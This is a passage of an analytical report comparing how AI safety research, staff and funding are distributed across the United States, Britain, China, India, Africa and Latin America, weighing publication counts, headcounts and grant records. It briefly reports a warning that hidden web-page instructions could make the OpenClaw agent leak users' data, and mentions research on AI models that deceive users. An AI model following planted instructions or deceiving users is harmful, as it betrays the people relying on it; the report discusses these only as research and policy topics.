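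The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, from October 2025, gives the likely reason. The observatory had built its own system for matching authors to institutions and countries, and warned that corrections had lowered some publication counts. It had also dropped a commercial database that supplied about 7% of its articles, but found that this affected regions fairly evenly. If the American total had stayed at 13,500, the share would have been 24%, so the new method probably accounts for at least three of the nine percentage points lost in the latest version.

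The observatory didn't explain the earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, which happened before this change. The number of articles had grown by half in a single update. If many of the new articles had no recorded institution, they would have lowered the American share. But they would also have lowered China's share, which stayed at 12%, so missing institutions can explain the fall only if China's output was growing fast enough to offset them.

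China's output did grow that fast, and output grew more slowly in the United States than in any of the other nine countries in the latest top ten. The United States had 3.3 times as many articles as China in the first version and 1.7 times as many in the latest. If both countries grew at a steady rate, the new method would have given a ratio of about 2.6 for 2017–2022. On that rough estimate, a little over half of the narrowing is real and the rest comes from changes in the data.

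Missing data on authors' institutions makes every country's share look too small. The ten leading countries account for at most 57% of the articles, so at least 43% come from elsewhere or have no recorded country. The OECD found that OpenAlex, one of the databases the observatory uses, lists authors' institutions for only about 51% of its AI publications. For example, if 30% of the safety articles had no recorded country, the American share of the rest would be 30% and China's would be 17%.

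China overtook the United States in 2025 in responsible AI papers accepted at major AI conferences, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index summarised in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Chinese researchers' accepted papers rose from 322 in 2024 to 812 in 2025, while American researchers' fell from 788 to 394. The United States still leads over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. A reversal this large in one year may partly reflect which papers or conferences Stanford included. The subject is also very broad, because Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) counts privacy and environmental sustainability among its dimensions.

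### Why papers and jobs give different shares

Britain has about 30% of the policy staff in McAleese's headcount but only 4% of the articles in the Almanac. India has no organisations in the headcount but nearly as many articles as Britain. The two counts are based on different definitions of AI safety, and one covers staff while the other covers articles.

A researcher in Chennai who makes medical image software more reliable is doing AI safety in the Almanac's sense, but wouldn't appear in a list of organisations concerned with catastrophic risk. The Almanac's ranking of companies is similarly broad. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, is eighth with 93 articles, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten. Those two companies may publish much of their safety work outside academic journals, or the observatory's records may not identify all of their papers.

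Counting papers also gives a lot of weight to universities. A doctoral student who writes three papers adds three to a country's total, while a full-time tester at the UK's AI Security Institute who writes only confidential reports adds nothing. The count doesn't measure how much each paper cost or how long it took, so the Almanac can't show whether a country has many permanent jobs in the field.

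The table compares the Almanac with an imagined count of everyone in the world who works on AI safety in the narrow sense.

| Feature of the Almanac | Effect on China's share | Effect on India's share |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out articles without an English title or abstract | lowers it | probably raises it slightly |
| Uses a broad definition of AI safety | probably raises it | probably raises it |
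| Counts papers instead of jobs | probably raises it | probably raises it |
| Includes some general AI research by mistake | probably raises it | probably raises it |
| Has no country for many articles | lowers it | lowers it |

The language rule matters most for China. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, Chinese is the most common language in academic publishing after English, and Chinese policies have made the country's publication data hard to obtain. China would need about 5,100 more articles, three quarters more than it has now, to match the American total, and nobody outside China can easily check whether that many exist. Indian academics publish mostly in English, so the rule excludes few of their articles and slightly improves India's relative position by excluding articles from other countries.

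General AI research included by mistake probably inflates the figures for China and the United States because they publish so much of it. The observatory's collection has about 460,000 AI articles from China and 262,000 from the United States, so the model has more Chinese articles to misclassify.

These errors bias the results in different directions, and no one has measured most of them. The Almanac is good evidence that China and India have produced thousands of papers related to making AI systems reliable and fair, but weak evidence about how many people there work on catastrophic risks.

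### Who advised on the International AI Safety Report, and who wrote it

Membership of expert groups shows whose views reach governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on what the most capable AI models can do and what risks they pose. Governments commissioned the series after the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The 2026 edition is closer to the narrow sense of AI safety than the previous one, which also covered bias, privacy and copyright.

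Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated one person to an advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues say the panel gave only technical feedback and the writers had full discretion over the content. A separate group of well-known researchers also reviewed the draft as senior advisers.

The table places panel members in the country that nominated them, and writers and senior advisers in the country where their institution has its main office. The contributors' list doesn't give nationalities. The writers include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the project from Montreal.

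| Country or region | Panel nominees | Writers | Senior advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Canada | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rest of Europe | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Africa | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Other countries | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| International bodies | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Not placed | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 32 | 34 | 24 |

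American and British institutions employ 22 of the 34 writers (65%), about the same as the two countries' combined share of policy staff in McAleese's headcount. That share would not change even if the three unplaced writers all worked in Africa. The only writer at a Chinese organisation is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI.

The panel is far more evenly spread because each country had one seat. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda each had a nominee, as did Brazil, Chile and Mexico. As with seats in the network of AI safety institutes, these numbers don't measure how many experts each country has.

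The UK government's July 2025 list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but the finished report lists no US nominee. The lack of a nominee had no visible effect on the number of American writers.

Nominees also differed in background. On the July 2025 list, India's and Brazil's were professors, at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and the University of São Paulo respectively, while Kenya's was a ministry official. Each could raise a local concern or point out an error, but the writers decided whether to act on it.

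Senior advisers came from a slightly wider range of places than the writers. Two worked at Tsinghua University, one at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and one at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. None was at an institution in India or Africa, but the outside reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies and NASSCOM, an Indian technology industry association.

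The United Nations' own scientific panel on AI has a wider remit and a different structure. According to the UN's *Panel Members*, its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Experts from poorer countries sit on the panel itself, whereas most of those involved in the International AI Safety Report could only comment on other people's drafts.

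## China: local institutions that outside counts miss

China had about 4% of the staff in McAleese's headcount but 12% of the articles in the Almanac. This may be because few people in China work full-time on AI safety, or because English-language searches miss many who do. Chinese institutions' own pages, and studies by people who read Chinese sources, suggest that both explanations are partly right. They also show that the headcount included some people in China who probably shouldn't have been counted.

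Counting is difficult partly because Chinese has one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety and security. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, warns that Chinese work on "AI security" has its own history. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, published a framework on the subject in 2018. An English search for "AI safety" can miss such work, while a Chinese search for 安全 also returns material on cybersecurity and censorship. For example, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require safety assessments that mainly check whether a model will produce politically sensitive text, which hardly counts as AI safety even in the broad sense.

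### A network of eight institutions

The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It debuted publicly in Paris in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. The fullest account of it is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

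The association has eight members:

- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking
- four research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- two bodies linked to the industry ministry: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development

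Singer and colleagues found that the association mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It doesn't test AI models itself, although several members do. In 2024, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute. With a network, the government didn't have to choose between them. Canada and India chose a structure similar to France's.

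The association's legal relationship with the state is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who publicly champions it, wrote that it had government support. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers update by the Carnegie study's writers, reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, later confirmed this in public.

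Most of the association's known activity consists of meetings. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. A year later it organised a private discussion there on testing and standards. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and India, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026). The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that a new world AI organisation would take over the association's role, but that evidently hadn't happened by July 2026.

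### Ten staff or none

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the association as having 10 full-time-equivalent staff. But in 2026 the MATS contractor wrote in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* that the association had "no staff and almost no budget".

McAleese worked from websites. In February 2025, DigiChina found that the association's website named ten "experts" but no director or other staff. McAleese doesn't explain his figure, but he may have counted those names. Many of the ten held senior positions at member institutions. One of them, Andrew Yao, runs two institutes at Tsinghua and has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

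If ten such people each spent half a day a week on the association, they would equal one full-time equivalent.

The contractor's figure of zero counts only people employed by the association itself. A Carnegie study by Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget in June 2025, and AI Frontiers repeated this a few months later. These sources are not fully independent, because the same authors wrote both pieces and the contractor's notes draw on the Carnegie study. However, two of the three keynote speakers at the July 2026 event worked at Tsinghua and the third at the Shanghai laboratory, which fits the description of an association without its own staff.

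Neither figure measures how much work the members do for the association. Its listed phone number and address are both at Tsinghua, so someone on Tsinghua's payroll presumably answers its calls. The safest method is to enter zero for the association and count AI safety staff at each member. McAleese's tables instead include the association but none of its members, apart from one research group at Peking University.

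### Groups counted twice and groups left out

The table lists the main bodies. "Not listed" means that McAleese had no entry for the institution.

| Body | Started | Backing | FTEs in the 2025 headcount | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association | 2025 | eight member institutions, with government support | 10 | international meetings |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | 2024 | serves the city of Beijing | 5 | model evaluations, ethics and governance |
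| Center for Long-term AI | 2022 | led by a state academy professor | 12 | research |
| Concordia AI | 2020 | social enterprise | 8 | reports, risk monitoring, international dialogue |
| Yaodong Yang's group | 2022 | Peking University | 10 | safety of language models |
| Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment | by 2025 | state academy and two universities | not listed | safety risks and governance |
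| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | 2020 | government | not listed | safety tests, risk framework |
| CAICT | before 2018 | industry ministry | not listed | model evaluations, industry commitments |

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation, leads three of these bodies. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founding director of the Center for Long-term AI, and director of the Key Laboratory. Some researchers may well work for more than one of them, so the headcount's figures of 5 and 12 could include some of the same people.

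Correcting these entries makes China look smaller at first. Counting the association as zero lowers China's total across both of McAleese's tables from 45 to 35. If all five people at the Beijing institute also belong to the Center for Long-term AI, the two corrections together lower the total to 30 and China's share of the field from about 4% to just under 3%.

The Beijing institute, which calls itself Beijing-AISI, isn't a member of the association, though Zeng appears on the association's website. The institute describes its work as monitoring and evaluating AI risks, developing safeguards and building "Safe AI Foundational Models". Singer and colleagues found that it appeared to evaluate Chinese models. Five people could do only a small part of this work, so the institute either relies on researchers from other institutions or plans to do much more than it can at its present size.

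The Key Laboratory is the Beijing group that a researcher from Berkeley told McAleese he had missed. According to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*, the Institute of Automation leads it, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. Adding all the laboratory's researchers to the headcount could count some people twice, because one partner is Yang's university and the laboratory's director runs two bodies already included.

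Concordia AI's spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, gives a better idea of how many technical groups the headcount missed. It found that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, and it identified 11 key research groups that had written a large portion of them.

If Yang's group is among Concordia's 11 and the other ten are the same size, McAleese's technical table is missing 100 people, and China's share of technical staff would be about 16% instead of less than 2%. If the other ten are half that size, the share would be about 9%. Even 9% may be too high, because university groups often work on several subjects and their students move on. But Concordia's count dates from 2024, and more groups may have formed since.

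The same report's count of fifteen papers a month, or about 180 a year, covers only safety work on the most capable models. The Almanac's broader count averages about 1,130 Chinese articles a year for 2019 to 2024, and the 2024 figure must have been well above that because output grew so fast. On this rough comparison, work on the most capable models made up less than a sixth of what the Almanac counts as Chinese AI safety research.

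### What Concordia and the state laboratories produce

Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise. Its founder, Brian Tse, is a former investment banker and an affiliate of GovAI in Britain, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian TSE* (2025). Concordia's staff engage with the United Nations, AI summits and informal diplomatic talks, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

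Concordia AI publishes a great deal for a group that McAleese put at eight people. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, had reached its 31st regular brief by the end of October 2026. In July 2026 Concordia released a new edition of its national report, with an interactive website, and a second version of its platform for tracking the risks of leading AI models. In an earlier update from the platform, in May, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Because all of this is in English, it is among the easiest Chinese work for foreigners to find, so they may overestimate how typical Concordia is.

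The state laboratories are much larger, but safety is only part of their work. In 2024 the think tank IAPS looked for Chinese institutions that already did the job of an AI safety institute. Its *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* singles out five, including CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and TC260, a national standards committee. The full report, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), notes that the Shanghai laboratory exists mainly to support China's AI industry and that safety is not its stated focus. A count of AI safety researchers would be equally misleading if it included all of the laboratory's staff or left the laboratory out.

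The laboratory nevertheless does substantial safety work. In 2025 it published a framework with Concordia for managing the risks of frontier AI, and tests of Chinese and foreign models. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese researchers had previously paid little attention to dangers such as AI systems that deceive their users or help people make biological or chemical weapons. The laboratory ran some of the tests on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so British spending added a little to Chinese capacity in a way that no grant record would show.

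CAICT evaluates companies' models and in 2026 was inviting Chinese developers to register for a new round, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Singer and colleagues describe a range of evaluations by CAICT and other members, including some that check for outputs the government considers harmful to China's image and others that check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality and nature of these tests are sometimes unclear. A count of CAICT's model testers would therefore not show how many work on catastrophic risks.

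China's security agencies do some of this work too. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, leak its users' data. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the Ministry of State Security followed with a guide, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". These warnings concern AI systems already in use, so they count as AI safety in the broad sense. Outsiders cannot tell how many people the ministry has on such work, which is also true of the National Security Agency in the United States.

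### How money reaches Chinese researchers

Most Chinese AI safety researchers work at universities or state institutes, which pay their salaries from general budgets. Under the 2017 national AI plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology funded basic research and practical applications (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Chinese and foreign investors also put large sums into AI companies. Neither the ministry's funding nor the private investment has a separate published total for safety. If a professor at Peking University moves half her group from making language models faster to making them safer, China's safety capacity grows without any new grant.

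This arrangement favours people who already have an academic post. It helps less if someone wants to leave a technology company and work on catastrophic risks at an independent organisation, a kind of job that ChinaTalk's writer found scarce in Beijing.

Chinese law makes it difficult for foreign foundations to pay for such jobs. Since January 2017, a foreign non-profit operating in mainland China has had to either find an approved Chinese body to supervise it and register an office with the police, or work through a Chinese partner and file each temporary activity. Chinese organisations may not accept money for activities in the country from a foreign non-profit that has done neither. Ordinary exchanges between universities and scientific institutes come under other rules, so researchers at an American university can probably write a joint paper with colleagues at Tsinghua more easily than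 an American foundation can fund a new group in Beijing.

American politics also discourages American grants to Chinese institutions. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the association's members, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers with the organisations it names. According to AI Frontiers, the list doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but the boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI, and the listing is bound to discourage such contact. For example, if an American foundation wanted to pay the academy and a laboratory in California to test jointly whether a model can design a pathogen, its lawyers would have to work out whether sharing the test counts as transferring technology.

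Members of Congress have also proposed restricting AI research collaboration with China. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers worry collaboration could improve Chinese capabilities that have both military and civilian uses. They have some reason to worry, because a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably would also make it more useful to an army. But the concern applies much less to a meeting about warning signs of loss of control than to shared code. A foundation might avoid funding either if it fears that a congressional committee won't distinguish between them.

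Other governments have been freer than the American one to work with China. Singapore has worked with the Beijing academy on adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations. European foundations would face the same Chinese law as American ones, but less pressure from Congress.

### Foreign grants for dialogue

The clearest examples of foreign grants connected with China fund dialogue. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists, who have issued joint statements on the dangers of advanced AI. Andrew Yao is one of the main conveners.

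The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two one-year grants for the dialogues: $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* copies a record of two more grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), totaling $1,167,513. Those grants were for the forum's general work on AI policy, so some of the money may not have gone to the dialogues.

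The four grants total about $1.6 million, or 1% of Coefficient's grant to Resolution. Longterm Wiki also lists a $580,000 grant to the forum in 2024 without naming the funder. It could be a duplicate of one of the two Open Philanthropy grants, so the total excludes it.

None of these grants went to a Chinese institution. The recipient, the Safe AI Forum, counts as American in the policy headcount above. It has 8 full-time equivalents there, the same number as Concordia. China's share of the money is zero whether the grants are counted by where the funder is based, where the recipient is based or where the staff work. China would have a share only if the grants were counted by which governments the work aims to influence.

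The dialogues can still affect China. Singer and colleagues trace the association's origins partly to contacts Chinese scientists made through international meetings and statements. A few hundred thousand dollars may have helped persuade well-connected people who then set up an institution with the state's approval. This is plausible but hard to test, because Yao and others might have come to the same views without the meetings.

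### Which part of the gap is real

China really does have few independent organisations. Concordia is the only body in the table that is clearly outside the state and the universities, and even if the count missed a few groups of its size, China would not be close to London or Washington. Western grants to Chinese institutions are probably also as rare as they appear, since Chinese law and American politics both push funders towards recipients elsewhere.

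Much of the gap in technical research comes from how it is measured. McAleese's figure of under 2% is hard to believe given Concordia's 11 groups and the missing state laboratories. China's share of the world's technical staff seems more likely to be between 5% and 15%. The Almanac's publication figures suggest an even higher share if AI safety is defined broadly.

Undercounting doesn't explain the whole gap between China and the United States. In late 2025, AI Frontiers judged China's AI safety field "far less mature" than the American one in both technical and policy work. It knew about the laboratories that McAleese left out, so their omission can't explain its judgment. It also reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. DeepSeek signed a Chinese version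 of the commitments in December 2024 but was not among the signatories in a second round the following summer.

The government's priorities also help explain the gap. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. A ministry that accepts this ranking has little reason to pay for many specialists. But official views may be changing. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

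Policy staff are the hardest group to judge. Without the association's ten, China has 25 in McAleese's table and would need 121 more to match Britain's 146. That is about 15 people at each of the association's eight members. CAICT and Tsinghua, which has several institutes working on AI policy, could plausibly have that many. The other six seem less likely to, unless the count includes everyone who works on 安全 in any sense.

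Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department. Even a modest team there would add to McAleese's total for China.

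## India, Africa and Latin America: local organisations and their accounts

McAleese's headcount lists no organisations in India, Africa or Latin America. It wrongly omits at least six African groups that work on AI safety in the narrow sense, most of which rely on volunteers. Larger African and Indian centres work mostly on AI safety in the broad sense. They get money from governments, companies and development agencies, and this money seldom appears in AI safety grant records.

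### India: a university centre and an independent lab

The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) is part of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, a public engineering university in Chennai. A government minister inaugurated it on 27 April 2023, according to India Today NE's *IIT Madras launches the Centre for Responsible AI with Google's funding*. The Times of India's *IIT Madras opens 'Centre for Responsible AI', Google joins onboard as member* (2023) reports that Google contributed $1 million. That is almost half of what the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, reportedly allocated to safe and trusted AI. CeRAI has since announced the telecoms company Ericsson as another top-tier member. Its website names about twenty people but also covers affiliates and alumni, so the list is not a reliable count of staff.

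CeRAI's research is mostly about AI systems already in use. Its *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance* describes eight initiatives and reports. One covers how algorithms and human managers jointly control delivery riders and other gig workers, which is AI safety only in the broad sense, if at all. The centre also has close links to the government. In December 2025 it hosted a conference on safe and trusted AI with the IndiaAI Mission, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025).

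Digital Futures Lab, a research group in Goa, studies how technology affects society in poorer countries. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Futures Lab* (2023), it started in September 2021 and has worked with the Omidyar Network, the Rockefeller Foundation and GIZ, Germany's development agency. The group's newsletter about its activities in May, *Issue #32* (2026), names four staff members, whose subjects included AI in Asian courts, AI and gender, and the risks of small AI models in engineering.

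IIT Madras' *Urvashi Aneja* lists Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, as an associate research fellow at CeRAI too, so adding the two organisations' headcounts together would count at least one person twice.

Neither organisation focuses on catastrophic risk, so adding both to a narrow count would change India's total very little. People in India may still work on such risks without being counted. A doctoral student in Delhi who studies deceptive AI models, for example, would not appear in either organisation's records or in a search for safety organisations.

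### Africa: funded centres and unpaid groups

The table lists the main African organisations, using descriptions that they or others gave in 2025 and 2026. An empty cell means there is no confirmed figure.

| Organisation | Base | Started | People | Known money | Main sense of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Center on AI Governance | South Africa | about 2024 | 13 | Canadian and British governments, foundations, companies | broad |
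| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Cape Town | 2025/26 | | Canadian and British governments | mostly broad |
| AI Safety South Africa | Cape Town | | at least 4 | $251,000, plus money for a fellowship | narrow |
| ILINA Program | Kenya | | | $294,000 to its coordinator | narrow |
| Pause AI Kenya | Nairobi | February 2025 | volunteers | just over €5,000 | narrow |
| AI Safety East Africa | several countries | 2025 | volunteers | founders' own money | narrow |
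| AI Safety Nigeria | Nigeria | by December 2025 | 3 named leaders | almost none | narrow |
| AI Safety Hub Nigeria | Nigeria | 2025 | 6 leaders | seeking its first year's funding | mostly narrow |

The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* describes a team of 13 in its second year of operation. Two foreign public bodies, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, fund its main projects. These are an African observatory on responsible AI and an index that compares how countries protect human rights when they use AI. More than 150 researchers around the world gather data for the index, but they are not part of the centre's staff.

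The centre also co-leads the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town, using a multi-year grant from the same two donors. The hub covers technical work on making AI systems reliable and protecting them from attack. One of its main projects so far catalogues the harms that AI causes to women and girls. A funder's database would show a large grant for "AI safety" in Africa, but perhaps little of the money goes to work on catastrophic risk.

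AI Safety South Africa is closer to the organisations in McAleese's tables. Its fundraising page, *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, reports $117,000 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for general support. The organisation also won $134,000 from the UK's AI Security Institute for research on how to test AI models well. The British government has therefore paid for narrow-sense work in Africa, though the amount is tiny compared with the institute's own budget.

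The fellowship brought researchers to Cape Town for three months in early 2026 to study problems such as how AI systems behave when they interact. Each fellow cost about $20,500, including a stipend, housing and travel. METR's top salary would pay for 24 fellows, although METR is hiring people with much more experience. Over 1,000 people applied for the fellowship. The organisers had money for six fellows when they published the appeal, and Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that ten took part.

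The fellows were recruited worldwide, so how much capacity Cape Town gains depends on how many of them stay. The organisers hope that the city will suit people who can't easily get a British or American visa, and that universities there will hire some of the fellows.

Kenya's ILINA Program trains African researchers to work on the largest risks from AI. Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 for its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, to run a fellowship for students and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. The grant's stated subjects were effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a key moral priority. A strict count of AI safety funding might therefore include only part of the grant.

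Grant records can place ILINA's money outside Africa. Abungu is a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, so a database that uses the grantee's address could put the $294,000 in Britain. ILINA's newer appeal is for $12,000 stipends for junior fellows and was $79,950 short of its goal. ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as its fiscal sponsor, so a database that records only the sponsor would assign those donations to California.

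ILINA's junior researchers do both technical and policy work. In *Now*, ashioyajotham (2026) describes building controls that detect and correct deceptive behaviour inside an AI model, then testing whether they also work in Swahili. Another junior scholar, Gathoni Ireri, studies how policy could limit manipulation by AI. Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri* lists a second job for her at the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative, which helps to lead the African Hub, so a headcount that doesn't check for duplicates would include her in both Kenya and South Africa.

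The Nigerian groups are younger and poorer. AI Safety Nigeria has started reading groups at two universities and organised what it calls the country's first AI safety summit, where the head of the government's information technology agency was the main speaker. In January 2026 it was seeking $2,500 for monthly training through a fundraiser called *Learn & Launch*, which had raised nothing with 28 days left. A separate organisation, AI Safety Hub Nigeria, offers a free four-week course and plans groups at four to six universities in its first year. On its page, *Building Africa's Pipeline Into Global AI Safety*, it asks for money to cover that year.

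Other groups hardly exist yet. CAIRN's *Centre for African AI Risk and Governance* describes a research centre that planned to move from concept to operation between July and December 2026. Pause AI Kenya is a volunteer branch of the international campaign group. Counting such groups as organisations would make Africa look much stronger than counting salaries would.

The known awards to narrow-sense groups in Africa total about $675,000, more than half of which is for AI Safety South Africa. The total includes $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a conditional pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, both for the Cape Town fellowship. All of these awards together equal less than 0.5% of Coefficient's grant to Resolution. They were too small to appear in the sample of twenty in which Africa received nothing, and including them would raise Africa's share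 of the money only slightly above zero.

The correction to the headcount would be similarly small. If AI Safety South Africa and ILINA each had ten full-time staff, which is probably an overestimate, Africa would have less than 2% of the people in McAleese's two tables. Adding all 13 people at the Global Center on AI Governance would raise the share to about 3%.

### Latin America: digital rights groups and an incomplete list

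The Latin American groups that appear in international networks mostly work on digital rights and technology policy. They include the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) and Derechos Digitales, based in Chile.

Data Privacy Brasil, a third such group, runs a fund with the Aapti Institute in India and Paradigm Initiative, an African organisation. The fund supports short research and advocacy projects on how data collection affects democracy. Data Privacy Brasil says the second round attracted more than 80 proposals from across the Global South. Organisations in Asia, Africa and Latin America choose the recipients, which is rare in the AI safety grant records. But the projects cover subjects such as data centres, disability and public digital services, and few if any would count as AI safety in the narrow sense.

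Data Privacy Brasil's *Global South Alliance* describes a coalition of digital rights groups that began in 2022 and later grew to 26 members. The coalition's size shows that poorer countries have many organisations with relevant experience of technology policy. For example, a lawyer in São Paulo who has challenged a city's use of facial recognition already knows how to obtain documents from a reluctant public body, though she would still have to learn how AI developers test for dangerous capabilities.

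These organisations are a very incomplete guide to Latin America, because international networks favour groups that work partly in English. Such networks could easily miss a student group in Buenos Aires or a research team in Mexico City that publishes only in Spanish. Professors in Brazil and Chile were also senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, so the region has some academic expertise. The zero for Latin America in McAleese's headcount is therefore best treated as unknown.

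### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Organisations from all three regions now share a network, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Its five founders are Digital Futures Lab, CeRAI, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps.

The annual report of the Global Center on AI Governance lists 15 members and describes them as coming from Africa, India and Latin America, which is only roughly true. The Khazanah Research Institute is Malaysian, the Collective Intelligence Project is American, and another member is a laboratory of Cognizant, an American technology company. Only two of the 15, ITS Rio and Derechos Digitales, are clearly Latin American.

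Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) includes a transcript of the launch, at which Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab set out five projects for the first year:

- tests of how well AI models work in many languages
- a classification of AI harms to women, for use in a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
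- better methods for evaluating AI, including its effects on jobs
- an evaluation of whether AI health tools meet doctors' needs

All five are AI safety in the broad sense, but some of the results could also help narrow-sense work. For example, a team that can write good tests in Hindi or Yoruba could adapt them to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests in those languages.

The speakers offered support but named no budget for the network. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission promised "all necessary support". Microsoft's representative cited the company's plan to spend $50 billion across the Global South by the end of the decade, but that money is for infrastructure such as data centres, not for the network. Cognizant offered free software for evaluating AI and reporting incidents. Aneja asked CeRAI's head, Balaraman Ravindran, about the lack of investment in safety. One of them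 said there was "not enough money", but the transcript runs the two speakers together, so it is unclear which. Ravindran then moved on to coordination.

Ravindran said that several networks with similar aims were starting at about the same time, including one in Africa, one in China and one through the United Nations. He wondered how many of them a foundation such as Gates would want to fund. If four networks each hire a director and hold an annual conference, much of a small total budget could go on administration. A single network would avoid that, but it would give a few founders more control over which problems count.

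Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, supported the network but said it had come late. He asked for regional branches, a yearly exercise in which experts try to make AI models misbehave, and a safety report from the Global South. By May the network had announced the report, whose first edition is due before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. It will cover how poorer countries use AI, what harms result and where existing safety methods fall short. The announcement, in Digital Futures Lab's newsletter, lists two chairs and an advisory panel but no funder.

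Foreign money sometimes pays for people from these regions to attend meetings. Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* reports that one project paid for about four dozen academics and civil society experts to travel to the summit. Such funding brings new voices into the discussion, but it doesn't pay their salaries for the rest of the year.

### What practitioners describe

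People who work in these regions describe obstacles that don't appear in a count of organisations. Anthonio Oladimeji, who leads AI safety work in Nigeria, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who hear that description often pause politely, as if they doubt that the work is really AI safety.

Some of Oladimeji's work, such as language tools for mental health in Hausa, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, would fall outside the narrow definition. But Oladimeji also wants Nigerian officials to understand how people could misuse AI and how human control over it could fail. That goal fits the narrow definition well, and a funder who judged the whole portfolio by its mental health tools would miss it.

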